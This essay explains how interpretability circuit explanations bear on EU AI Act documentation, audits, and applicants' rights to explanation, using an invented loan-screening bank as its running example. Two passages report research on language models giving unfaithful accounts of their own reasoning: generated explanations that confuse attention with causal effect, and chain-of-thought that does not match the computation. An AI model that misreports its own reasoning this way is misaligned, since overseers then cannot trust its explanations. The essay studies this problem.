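# Circuit explanations as evidence in AI compliance audits: what technical documentation can and cannot establish

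## What a compliance file is and what a circuit explanation is

A circuit explanation describes which parts of a neural network cause a given output and what each part does. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies the values a model computes internally as well as its answers. A compliance file is a set of documents that a company offers as proof that a system meets a legal requirement. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document them, and some software now uses circuit explanations for part of that documentation.

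Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model. For one applicant, the model receives the text "The applicant credit score is 620. The loan should be" and continues it with "denied", so the bank declines the loan. An auditor later finds a diagram in the system's compliance file. It shows arrows leading from "620" through fourteen attention heads (components that move information between words) to "denied". What can the auditor conclude from this diagram?

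The bank is invented, but the diagram is plausible. Glassbox, an open-source package, accepts the same prompt, picks out the heads in a small language model and drafts a report under the headings of Annex IV, the Act's list of what technical documentation must contain. Its developers report that it found a circuit of 14 heads in 1.8 seconds on a similar credit prompt. They describe the output in the manual as a "documentation aid, not legal certification".

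### Who writes the file, and who reads it

The provider writes the compliance file. A provider is the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name, while a deployer is a party that uses one; a bank that builds its own screening model is both. Under *Article 11* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale or into use, and must keep it up to date. The article names two kinds of reader, national authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations officially designated to assess products), but not the declined applicant. *Article 18*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires the provider to keep the file available to the authorities for ten years after launch, so someone may well read the diagram long after its author has left. It also requires a bank to keep the file with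 the records that financial-services law already requires.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses it. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring, *Article 43* in the European Commission's text prescribes internal control without a notified body. (The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of 2026, also changed this article, and the Commission's page does not yet show the changes.) Under internal control, according to Mishcon's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider examines the information in its own technical documentation and assesses whether the system complies. The bank's own staff will therefore probably be the first to judge its diagram.

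In an outside audit, someone other than the provider makes that judgement. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation. It notes that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies seldom publish the results. External auditors can be commercial firms, researchers, civil-society groups or notified bodies. The paper also describes notified bodies as evaluating systems for hiring and education, but Article 43 places those uses under internal control. The clearest case for a notified body is a biometric system whose provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. The body then examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. A bank can still hire an auditor voluntarily.

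The regulator's inspection comes later, once the system is on the market. Under *Article 74* in the European Commission's text, the inspector for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor, and a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu lets supervisors include this work in their ordinary supervision of banks. The supervisor gets full access to the documentation and to the data sets that the provider used for training and testing. The supervisor can get the source code only by giving reasons, and only if the code is necessary to assess conformity and the tests that the data and documents allow have been exhausted or found insufficient. Article 74 does not mention a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to recompute a circuit.

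### Layers, heads and logits

The bank's model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so a head at the last word of a sentence can retrieve information from a name near the beginning. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the list at each position separately. The heads and MLP add their results to the list at each position, and the next layer starts from the sum.

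Most of the examples below come from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million weights and twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so "head 9.9" is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If one token's logit is higher than another's by *d*, that token is e^*d* times as probable. Researchers therefore often measure a choice between two words by the logit difference, which is one word's logit minus the other's. The bank's diagram would be based on the logit difference between "denied" and "approved".

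That measure, the logit difference, compares only two words. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, using unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. Yet the right name's average probability was only 49%, and about half went to other words. A loan model could likewise make "denied" far more probable than "approved" while giving most of the probability to other words.

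### Patching and ablation on one sentence

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. They find circuits by intervening in the model and observing how its output changes.

Activation patching needs two runs. The clean run uses the sentence above. The corrupted run uses a version with the names swapped, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". The experimenter stores every head's output from the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run but replaces one head's output with its stored clean value. If the answer moves back towards "Mary", that head carries information that affects the choice.

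Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, did this for 50 sentences. The logit difference, which is the logit of the original correct name minus that of the other name, averaged 3.36 in the clean runs and −3.53 in the corrupted ones. Each head's score is the share of this 6.89 gap that the patch restores. Head 9.9 had the largest effect, at 17.4% or about 1.2 logits, but patching it still leaves the model at roughly −2.3, clearly favoring "John". The scores of the six strongest heads add up to 61.4%.

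These percentages depend on the experimenter's choices. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that using a different corrupted sentence can change the outcome, and that scoring by probabilities instead of logits can change the ranking of important components. In the loan case, the corrupted application might have a credit score of 780, no score, or another applicant's name, and each choice would make different heads appear important.

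In ablation, by contrast, the experimenter removes a component from an otherwise normal run and measures how much worse the model performs. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, since later layers may rely on the component's usual average value. They instead used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This average still indicates that a name is in that position, but not which name.

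Wang and colleagues' biggest surprise also came from ablation. Patching had identified three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, as crucial. But removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that had done little of this work before took over. An auditor who switched off the heads in the bank's diagram and still got "denied" therefore could not infer that the diagram was wrong. Even if the diagram were right, the auditor could not infer that these heads were the only route to the answer.

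Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its core follows a procedure a person could carry out. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name. When every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They left the MLPs largely unexplained, as well as why the steering heads attend where they do. To their knowledge, this was at the time the largest end-to-end attempt to explain a natural behaviour in a language model. The sentence about Mary and John remains the field's usual test and is the first example in Glassbox's manual.

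### Which models researchers trace now

Much of the work in 2026 still uses GPT-2 small. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program to prune the model's graph of heads and MLPs down to a circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studies the Mary and John task again, in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that a Stanford group trained from different random starting points. It searches for the smallest set of heads at the last word that can control the answer. In GPT-2 small, no single head scores above 0.073 on the paper's measure and no pair scores above 0.466, but a set of three scores above 0.9.

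So the same task in the same model can have a circuit of 26, six or three heads. These counts do not contradict each other because each uses a different definition. Wang and colleagues aimed to include every head that takes part, even backups, while Mahale kept the six with the largest effects, and the count of three is a minimum. An auditor therefore learns very little from a file that reports "fourteen heads" without giving the definition used.

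Larger models usually call for circuit tracing, a technique Anthropic developed. It starts by building a replacement model, an approximation of the original with parts that are easier to interpret. *WASD* (2026) describes the result as an attribution graph, a map of how information flowed during one prompt. Anthropic's researchers applied the method in 2025 to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights outsiders cannot get. Outsiders work with smaller, public models. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traces Gemma-2-2B-IT, a Google model with about two billion weights, and skips every prompt longer than 550 characters, or roughly ninety words, which is shorter than most loan applications. An attribution graph of the bank's model would describe an approximation of that model, on one applicant.

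Circuits also tend to get bigger as researchers include more of what the model does. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, identifies a circuit of 189 heads and does not claim that it is minimal. Some researchers instead build models to be easy to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents one in which eleven neurons, with all others set to zero, reproduce 95% of the probability that the full model gives to the word "eat". A bank could in principle commission such a model, but its circuits would not be evidence about the model the bank already runs.

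If the bank rents its model through another company's interface, it does not have the model's weights and cannot trace a circuit. Glassbox then uses behavioural tests instead, which measure how the output changes when the input is varied, and puts the results into the same report template. Its manual acknowledges that these results are weaker evidence than a circuit explanation.

### From circuit to explanation

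A list of attention heads explains nothing without a description of what they do, and writing that description is a separate task that can introduce its own errors. In circuit tracing, people have usually grouped the parts of a graph and labelled the groups by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to do both. On two-step questions about capital cities, the model produced a group for the unstated middle step in 97 of 100 prompts.

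Mahale's experiment shows how an explanation can misstate what was measured. A language model turned the circuit data into sentences, one of which attributes the prediction "Mary" to head 9.9 directing 66.5% of its attention to that name. The figure is correct, but it measures attention, and the head's causal share in the patching runs was 17.4%. Mahale also found that heads chosen by their attention patterns accounted for little of the prediction. The generated sentences still scored 99% for quality, on a scale that gives credit for naming heads and quoting percentages. A compliance officer would probably find such a sentence convincing for the same reasons.

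Two other kinds of explanation appear in compliance files and are easy to confuse with circuit explanations. Feature-importance scores rank the inputs, for instance income above postcode. Zars (2026), in *Analysing the decision making of machine learning models*, distinguishes finding which inputs influenced an output from finding which internal parts computed it. A model's own account of its reasoning is more text generated by the model, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses traced circuits to look for such mismatches.

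### Three claims

The auditor with the diagram of fourteen heads could be tempted to accept any of three claims.

One claim is that the description is true, meaning that these heads produced "denied" by doing what the caption describes. Patching and ablation provide direct evidence about this claim, and an auditor with the weights and the prompt can repeat them.

Another claim is that the decision was correct, meaning that this applicant was a bad risk or fell outside the bank's lending policy. Evidence for that is outside the network, in repayment records and the policy itself. In Glassbox's credit example, the user specifies which answer counts as "correct" (here, "approved"), and the circuit analysis takes that label as given. A circuit description can also be accurate when the model's answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model which relies on spotting the repeated name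 should make mistakes when both names repeat, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They concede that enough effort would have turned up these examples without the circuit. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out in a white paper that a lender with an opaque scoring model can hardly tell whether a particular score is wrong.

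The last claim is that the decision was fair or lawful. Judging fairness requires comparing people, and a diagram of one prompt covers only one applicant. To find out whether women get "denied" more often than men with the same finances, the auditor needs many decisions and needs to know who the applicants were. Lawfulness depends on other facts, such as whether the bank gave the applicant the explanation that data-protection and consumer-credit laws require. An accurate circuit in the bank's files doesn't show that it did.

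## What the law asks the documentation to show

The bank does not need a compliance file yet. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

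Even then, a system already on the market or in use by the relevant date falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its loan model in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could use it for years without writing the technical documentation. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

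The legislators gave late technical standards as a main reason for the delay. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a system that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft standard on transparency, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and human oversight. When the amending act passed in July 2026, providers still had no harmonised standard on transparency. National guidance, such as the *Conformity assessment guideline* from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, may help in the meantime, but it does not create the same presumption.

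Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. That is largely right for documentation, because the contents of Annex IV have not changed. But small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750), within certain financial limits, may now supply the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The Commission must draw up a form for this, and notified bodies must accept it. A small lender will probably write less, but it must still show that its system complies.

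### The nine points of Annex IV

Article 11 of the European Commission's text requires the documentation to show that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and to let its official readers check this themselves. Those requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Documentation that explained the model perfectly but omitted the data or the risk management would therefore not satisfy Article 11.

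The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the documentation in nine points, each required only as far as it is relevant to the system. None of them mentions circuits, so the second column of this table is an inference from the wording.

| Annex IV point | Could a circuit explanation help? | Other evidence needed | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | No, but this point identifies the version that a circuit must match | Purpose, provider, hardware, user interface, instructions for use | None |
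| 2. Design, development and testing | Yes, in describing the system's logic and its interpretation tools | Design choices, architecture, training data, test results, checks for discrimination, cybersecurity | Responsible persons sign and date test reports |
| 3. Functioning and control | Partly, as support for statements about limitations | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable risks, oversight measures | None |
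| 4. Choice of performance metrics | Only if the provider uses a circuit score as a metric | Reasons why each metric suits this system | None |
| 5. Risk management | A little, by suggesting failures to test for | The risk management process under Article 9 | None |
| 6. Changes over the lifecycle | Partly, by comparing circuits before and after an update | A record of the changes | None |
| 7. Standards | Possibly, if the provider has applied no harmonised standard | A list of standards, or a detailed description of the alternative solutions | None |
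| 8. Declaration of conformity | No | A copy of the declaration | The provider's signatory |
| 9. Monitoring after launch | A little, if the provider traces live cases | The monitoring plan and the system for evaluating performance | None |

A circuit explanation fits best under point 2, which requires the provider to describe the system's general logic. But to present a circuit as general logic, the bank would have to trace many applications, both approvals and denials, and show that the same heads perform the same function in them. Much of the rest of point 2 concerns the developers' choices, such as what they optimised for and what they assumed about the applicants. Tracing can't recover the evidence for those choices, which is in design papers and minutes.

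The same point requires the provider to describe the "relevance of the different parameters" but doesn't define "parameters". An engineer would usually take the word to mean the model's weights, while a lawyer would more likely think of the factors behind a decision, such as income and credit history. If the lawyer's reading is correct, a ranking of inputs would meet the requirement more directly than a diagram of attention heads.

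Annex IV requires test reports to be dated and signed by "the responsible persons". If the bank presents its circuit analysis as a test, someone must sign the report, even if software drafted it. Annex IV does not require that person to be independent of the developers or to know anything about interpretability.

Point 3 requires accuracy figures for the particular groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. For the loan model, the bank must compare predictions with repayments for each group. A circuit can't provide these figures because it contains no repayment data. The bank may also need to know applicants' ethnic groups, which is sensitive data that it normally may not process. A new Article 4a permits this processing to detect and correct bias, provided that it is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. The permission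 already applies, so providers can start this testing before their other duties begin.

A circuit also describes only one set of weights. If the bank retrains its model, the heads may change roles, and the old diagram describes a model no longer in use. Point 6 requires a description of relevant changes. A substantial modification also triggers a new conformity assessment, unless the system learns continuously and the provider planned and documented the change at the outset. The bank would need to repeat the tracing after each such change, and an auditor should check that the diagram matches the version in use.

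A bank that builds on another company's model depends on that company for access. Article 25, as amended, requires the supplier and the provider, here the bank, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The article does not mention weights, so a supplier could argue that test results and ordinary access to the model are enough. That argument would be hard to rebut, because no Annex IV point requires a circuit. Makers of free, open-source tools do not have to make such an agreement, so a bank that drafts its file with a package like Glassbox cannot use this article to get help from the developers.

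### No pass mark for an explanation

The Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). The provider must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. "Where applicable", these must cover the system's abilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no such abilities could plausibly leave this item out, but would still have the general duty of transparency.

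Software engineers have tried to connect these provisions with particular methods. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for providers, matches explainability techniques to several parts of Article 13 and describes them as directly providing information relevant to explaining the output. This is a reasonable account of where such material belongs in a file, but using a particular technique does not guarantee compliance with the article, which depends on whether the deployer can interpret the output. Even an accurate diagram of attention heads is of little use to a loan officer who cannot read it.

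Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system in use to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or reverse it. The word "correctly" is the closest the Act comes to requiring a true explanation, since an overseer with a false account of the model could easily misread its answers. The article also requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A technical diagram next to each denial might make that tendency worse. To show compliance, the bank would need to test whether its loan officers catch more of the model's errors with the diagram than without it.

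Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider chooses the accuracy metrics and declares the results in the instructions for use, while the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. The Act sets no minimum figure even for accuracy, which is comparatively easy to measure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions, and vagueness is a common complaint among experts.

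The EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for explanations. There is none in Articles 11, 13, 14 and 15, or in the rules on conformity assessment, the declaration of conformity and the right to an explanation, so the 87% that Wang and colleagues measured for their circuit would be neither a pass nor a fail. A provider may still report such a score. If the score counts as a performance metric, point 4 of Annex IV requires the provider to explain why it is appropriate for the system. A report writer who marks a circuit "compliant" because its score exceeds some value has made up that threshold.

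### Who checks the file

The law sets no threshold for the explanation, so much depends on who judges it. The provider judges it for credit scoring and for every other area in Annex III except biometrics: critical infrastructure, education, employment, other essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore write its own documentation, find it satisfactory and put the product on the market.

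Biometric systems, which include remote identification and emotion recognition, have a stricter route. Under Article 43 in the European Commission's text, their providers can choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications (a substitute the Commission can adopt). If neither is available, they must use a notified body. When standards are late, outside assessors therefore review more biometric files, while the bank still assesses itself. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

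AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the law governing the product. For many medical devices, that procedure involves a notified body, which must then also check the AI Act's requirements. The amending act clarifies that a manufacturer does not have to choose outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Where product law lets manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards, they may still do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already work under product law may assess these systems under certain conditions, and must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a product also falls under Annex III, the procedure in product law takes precedence.

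The Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Until then, the first outsider to read the bank's diagram will probably be a supervisor, and only if the supervisor decides to look. An equality body might also read it, because the amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work.

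The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises many of the systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. It can order a company to provide access to the system and explain it. Its exclusive powers do not cover the systems of financial institutions that the national financial supervisor already oversees, so the bank would answer to that supervisor even if it had trained its own general-purpose model.

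A provider that assesses its own system must still draw up and sign a declaration that the system meets the requirements, and keep it for ten years after launch, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 47*, a copy of the Act's text. Springlex's *Annex V EU declaration of conformity* adds that the declaration must give the signatory's name and function. The signatory vouches for the whole system, including its data, risk management and oversight, so an executive who signs because the circuit diagram looks convincing also takes responsibility for much that the diagram does not cover.

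Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated text, puts the maximum fine for false or misleading information at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €20 million. The lower figure applies to smaller firms, and the amending act extended that rule to small mid-caps, so a lender with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €1 million. Breaches of most other obligations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

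The fine for misleading information covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request from an authority or a notified body. A diagram that stays in the bank's archive does not trigger the fine, but sending it to the supervisor in answer to a request might. Suppose the bank traced twenty denials, found that the applicant's postcode mattered in six of them, and sent only the diagram for one of the other fourteen. That answer would be incomplete even if the diagram were accurate in every detail.

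### What a refused applicant can find out

The applicant has no right to the technical documentation, but under the European Commission's *Article 86* a person may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let consumers challenge the decision effectively. By that test, the applicant needs to know what to dispute, such as a wrong income figure.

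Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the legislators did not postpone it. But they postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so an applicant who invoked Article 86 today might be told that the bank's system does not yet count as high-risk.

The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that Article 86 remains secondary to this older right. That seems correct for a loan that software refuses without real human involvement. Article 86 adds more where a loan officer decides on the basis of the model's output, because the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based solely on automated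 processing.

The EU Court of Justice clarified what the GDPR right requires on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, indicated that she could not afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its assessment, but it declined to give details, citing trade secrecy.

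The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different result.

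A circuit diagram meets this standard poorly, because arrows through fourteen attention heads are much closer to a description of every step than to something a mobile phone customer could use. The bank can produce the explanation the Court suggested with a behavioural test, by changing the credit score in the application and rerunning the model until it finds the score at which "denied" becomes "approved". It can then tell the applicant that a score of, say, 660 would have been enough. The test does not require access to the model's weights, but the bank must also check that its other lending rules would not have led to a refusal anyway.

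Still, the explanation must describe the principles actually applied, so a plausible account written afterwards is not enough. If the bank tells applicants that their credit score decided the outcome, but patching shows that the model was responding to the postcode, the explanation does not meet this requirement. Mechanistic evidence could therefore help check the plain-language explanation, even though applicants never see that evidence.

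The Court also ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A judge might therefore see the bank's circuit diagram while the applicant receives only a paragraph of explanation in ordinary prose.

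American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars about complex algorithms that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued in 2022 and 2023.

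The regulation's official commentary gives more practical guidance than the EU texts. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. But the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The commentary also describes a way to choose the reasons, which is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 25 for length of employment, while people who only just qualified average 30 and 28. The lender would list income first, because the shortfall there is 20 points, compared with 3 for length of employment.

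This works well for a traditional scorecard, which adds up points. A language model doesn't assign points to factors such as income, so a lender using one needs another way to identify the principal reasons. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, but it is hard to know what "similar" means without a scorecard for comparison. A circuit explanation could help confirm that the model used a stated factor, but the diagram in the bank's file would support at most one reason, a low credit score. It would not show what in the applicant's financial history had lowered that score.

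Both legal systems require the lender to give its actual reasons, and neither requires it to disclose the model's internal workings. The American notice is shorter and more standardised, while the European explanation may need more detail about how the decision was made.

### How an assurance practitioner tests evidence

Neither the AI Act nor the credit rules contain a method for weighing one piece of evidence against another. Accountants have one for assurance engagements, in which an independent practitioner examines one party's claim and reports a conclusion others can rely on. The general international standard for engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Internal control under the AI Act is not an assurance engagement, because the provider both makes the claim and judges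 it, but a bank could still commission one from an outside firm.

The practitioner begins with the claim and the criteria for judging it. A bank's claim that "our loan model is explainable" is too vague to assess, because two competent people could reach opposite conclusions about it. The bank might claim instead that its model does not use applicants' names to decide on loans. It would then have to agree with the practitioner on criteria, such as that swapping names in a representative set of applications must change no more than a stated share of the decisions. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Since the AI Act contains no threshold for such a test, the bank and the practitioner would have to justify the one they use.

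Next, the practitioner considers what could make the claim false and designs a procedure with its own test cases for each possibility. For example, the model might react to names only when the credit score is borderline, or only to names that are rare in its training data. Every piece of evidence has to address a specific way the claim could be wrong, which a circuit diagram presented without a claim cannot do, however much work went into it.

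ISAE 3000 requires evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. The bank's diagram is relevant to the claim about names, since a head that carried the name to the answer would count against that claim. But the diagram is far from sufficient because it covers only one applicant, and its reliability depends on how the bank produced it. More evidence does not necessarily make up for poor quality. Tracing another thousand applicants would add quantity, but if the corrupted prompts never varied the name, all thousand diagrams would miss any effect of the name in the same way.

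How much evidence the practitioner needs also depends on the type of engagement. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner concludes that the claim is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. The phrase "independently assured" on the bank's website could refer to either type, so a reader would need to find out which one it was.

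Practitioners generally trust evidence from independent sources more than a company's own records, and evidence they obtain directly more than secondhand evidence. An assurance firm would therefore want to choose the applications itself and repeat the patching on the bank's model instead of accepting the finished diagram. This requires the model's weights, which a bank that rents its model cannot provide.

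## Why explaining a computation does not certify a decision

Suppose the bank gives the assurance firm the model's weights, and the firm chooses its own applications, repeats the patching and finds that the fourteen heads do exactly what the caption describes. The firm then has good evidence of how the model arrived at "denied", but no evidence that this decision was right or fair.

The argument for keeping these apart has three premises:

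1. A circuit explanation describes how a model produced an output.
2. Whether the output is correct depends on a standard outside the model.
3. Whether the output is fair depends on facts about the people it affects, and on a norm for comparing them.

Even a complete and true circuit explanation therefore cannot establish by itself that a decision was correct or fair. It may still be part of the evidence for either conclusion, and most of the real disagreement is about how much support it provides.

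### What makes an explanation valid

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the first premise precise by setting four conditions for a valid explanation in this field. The explanation must be about the neural network itself and not the software around it (model-level), refer to things that really exist in the network (ontic), follow an unbroken chain of causes from input to output (causal-mechanistic), and be open to refutation (falsifiable).

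They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A behaviourally faithful explanation predicts the same outputs as the model, while an explanatorily faithful one also matches the model's intermediate values, layer by layer. For example, suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least €30,000. The explanations "it compares the income with 30,000" and "it looks up the income in a long list of acceptable amounts" predict identical decisions. Auditors can tell which is true only by examining the values inside the model, so mechanistic evidence has an advantage here over behavioural tests.

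All of these conditions concern how well an explanation fits a network, not the applicant, repayment or the law, so a bad decision can have a valid explanation. As an extreme case, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a full record of every calculation that a network *f* performs on an input *x*. This record is a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*, but they consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For the loan model, it would prove that this application leads to "denied", but it would not establish whether the application should be denied.

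Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hope that explanations can teach people about the world. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that a theory which keeps making accurate new predictions is probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. By the same reasoning, the internal workings of a very successful network probably reflect real structure in what it models. A circuit from an excellent credit model might then be a clue to why people repay loans. But the argument assumes that the model is successful, and the bank can establish that only from repayment records.

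### One rule in two towns

In this invented example, a bank's model approves anyone with an income of at least €30,000 and denies everyone else. Researchers have explained the computation completely. They know which heads read the income, which components compare it with the threshold, and how the result becomes "approved" or "denied". The bank uses the model in two towns, Norwick and Sutley. In each town, 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply.

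| | Norwick | Sutley |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Group B approved | 580 (58%) | 360 (36%) |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 1,121 of 1,180 (95%) | 672 of 960 (70%) |
| Circuit | Identical | Identical |

The selection-rate ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most approved group, so in Sutley it is 36 / 60 = 0.60. The model uses income the same way in both towns, but incomes differ more between the groups in Sutley. An auditor could not work out either ratio from the circuit alone. With the towns' income figures as well, the auditor could calculate both ratios even before the bank launched the model. The explanation helps with that calculation, but the auditor could also simply run the model on representative applications.

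The ratio does not establish whether the lending is fair either. Someone who thinks lenders should treat equal incomes equally may see nothing wrong in Sutley, but the result will look wrong to anyone who thinks lenders should not deepen existing inequalities. US hiring guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but they do not govern loans, and EU discrimination law has no fixed threshold. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes what makes a rule unacceptably discriminatory as a "fundamental and contested question" and leaves it to policymakers.

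The repayment figures also show that whether the rule is correct depends on where the bank uses it. If the bank breaks even when 90% of borrowers repay, the rule is sound in Norwick but causes heavy losses in Sutley, where the largest employer has just closed. These figures cover only the people the bank approved. To find out how many refused applicants would have repaid, the bank would need trial loans or another lender's records.

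*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) holds that a model's reliability depends on its overall track record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want to know the model's reasons. They argue that an investor who gets a stock recommendation from an AI would like to hear about the business, not just that earlier tips worked out. Sutley gives them some support. An economist who knew that the model used only current income could have predicted trouble as soon as the closure was announced, months before the first missed payment. But the economist would have had to learn about the closure from another source, because no circuit contains that information.

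A simpler model would not remove the problem. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, dismiss explainable AI as "fool's gold" for policymakers and prefer interpretable models, even if these are sometimes less accurate. Their advice would help establish whether a description is true, but the bank's income rule is about as interpretable as a model can be, and it still produces both columns of the table.

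If a "correct" decision is one that follows the bank's written policy, a perfect explanation provides most of the evidence needed to establish correctness. If the policy is to approve everyone who earns at least €30,000, the explanation shows that the model follows it. Kroll and colleagues call a related property procedural regularity, meaning that a decision-maker applies announced rules consistently in every case, but they add that this does not make the rules good policy. Even to check for consistency, an auditor needs the policy itself, which comes from outside the model. Software engineers likewise need a specification of what a program should do before they can verify it.

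### From explanation to justification

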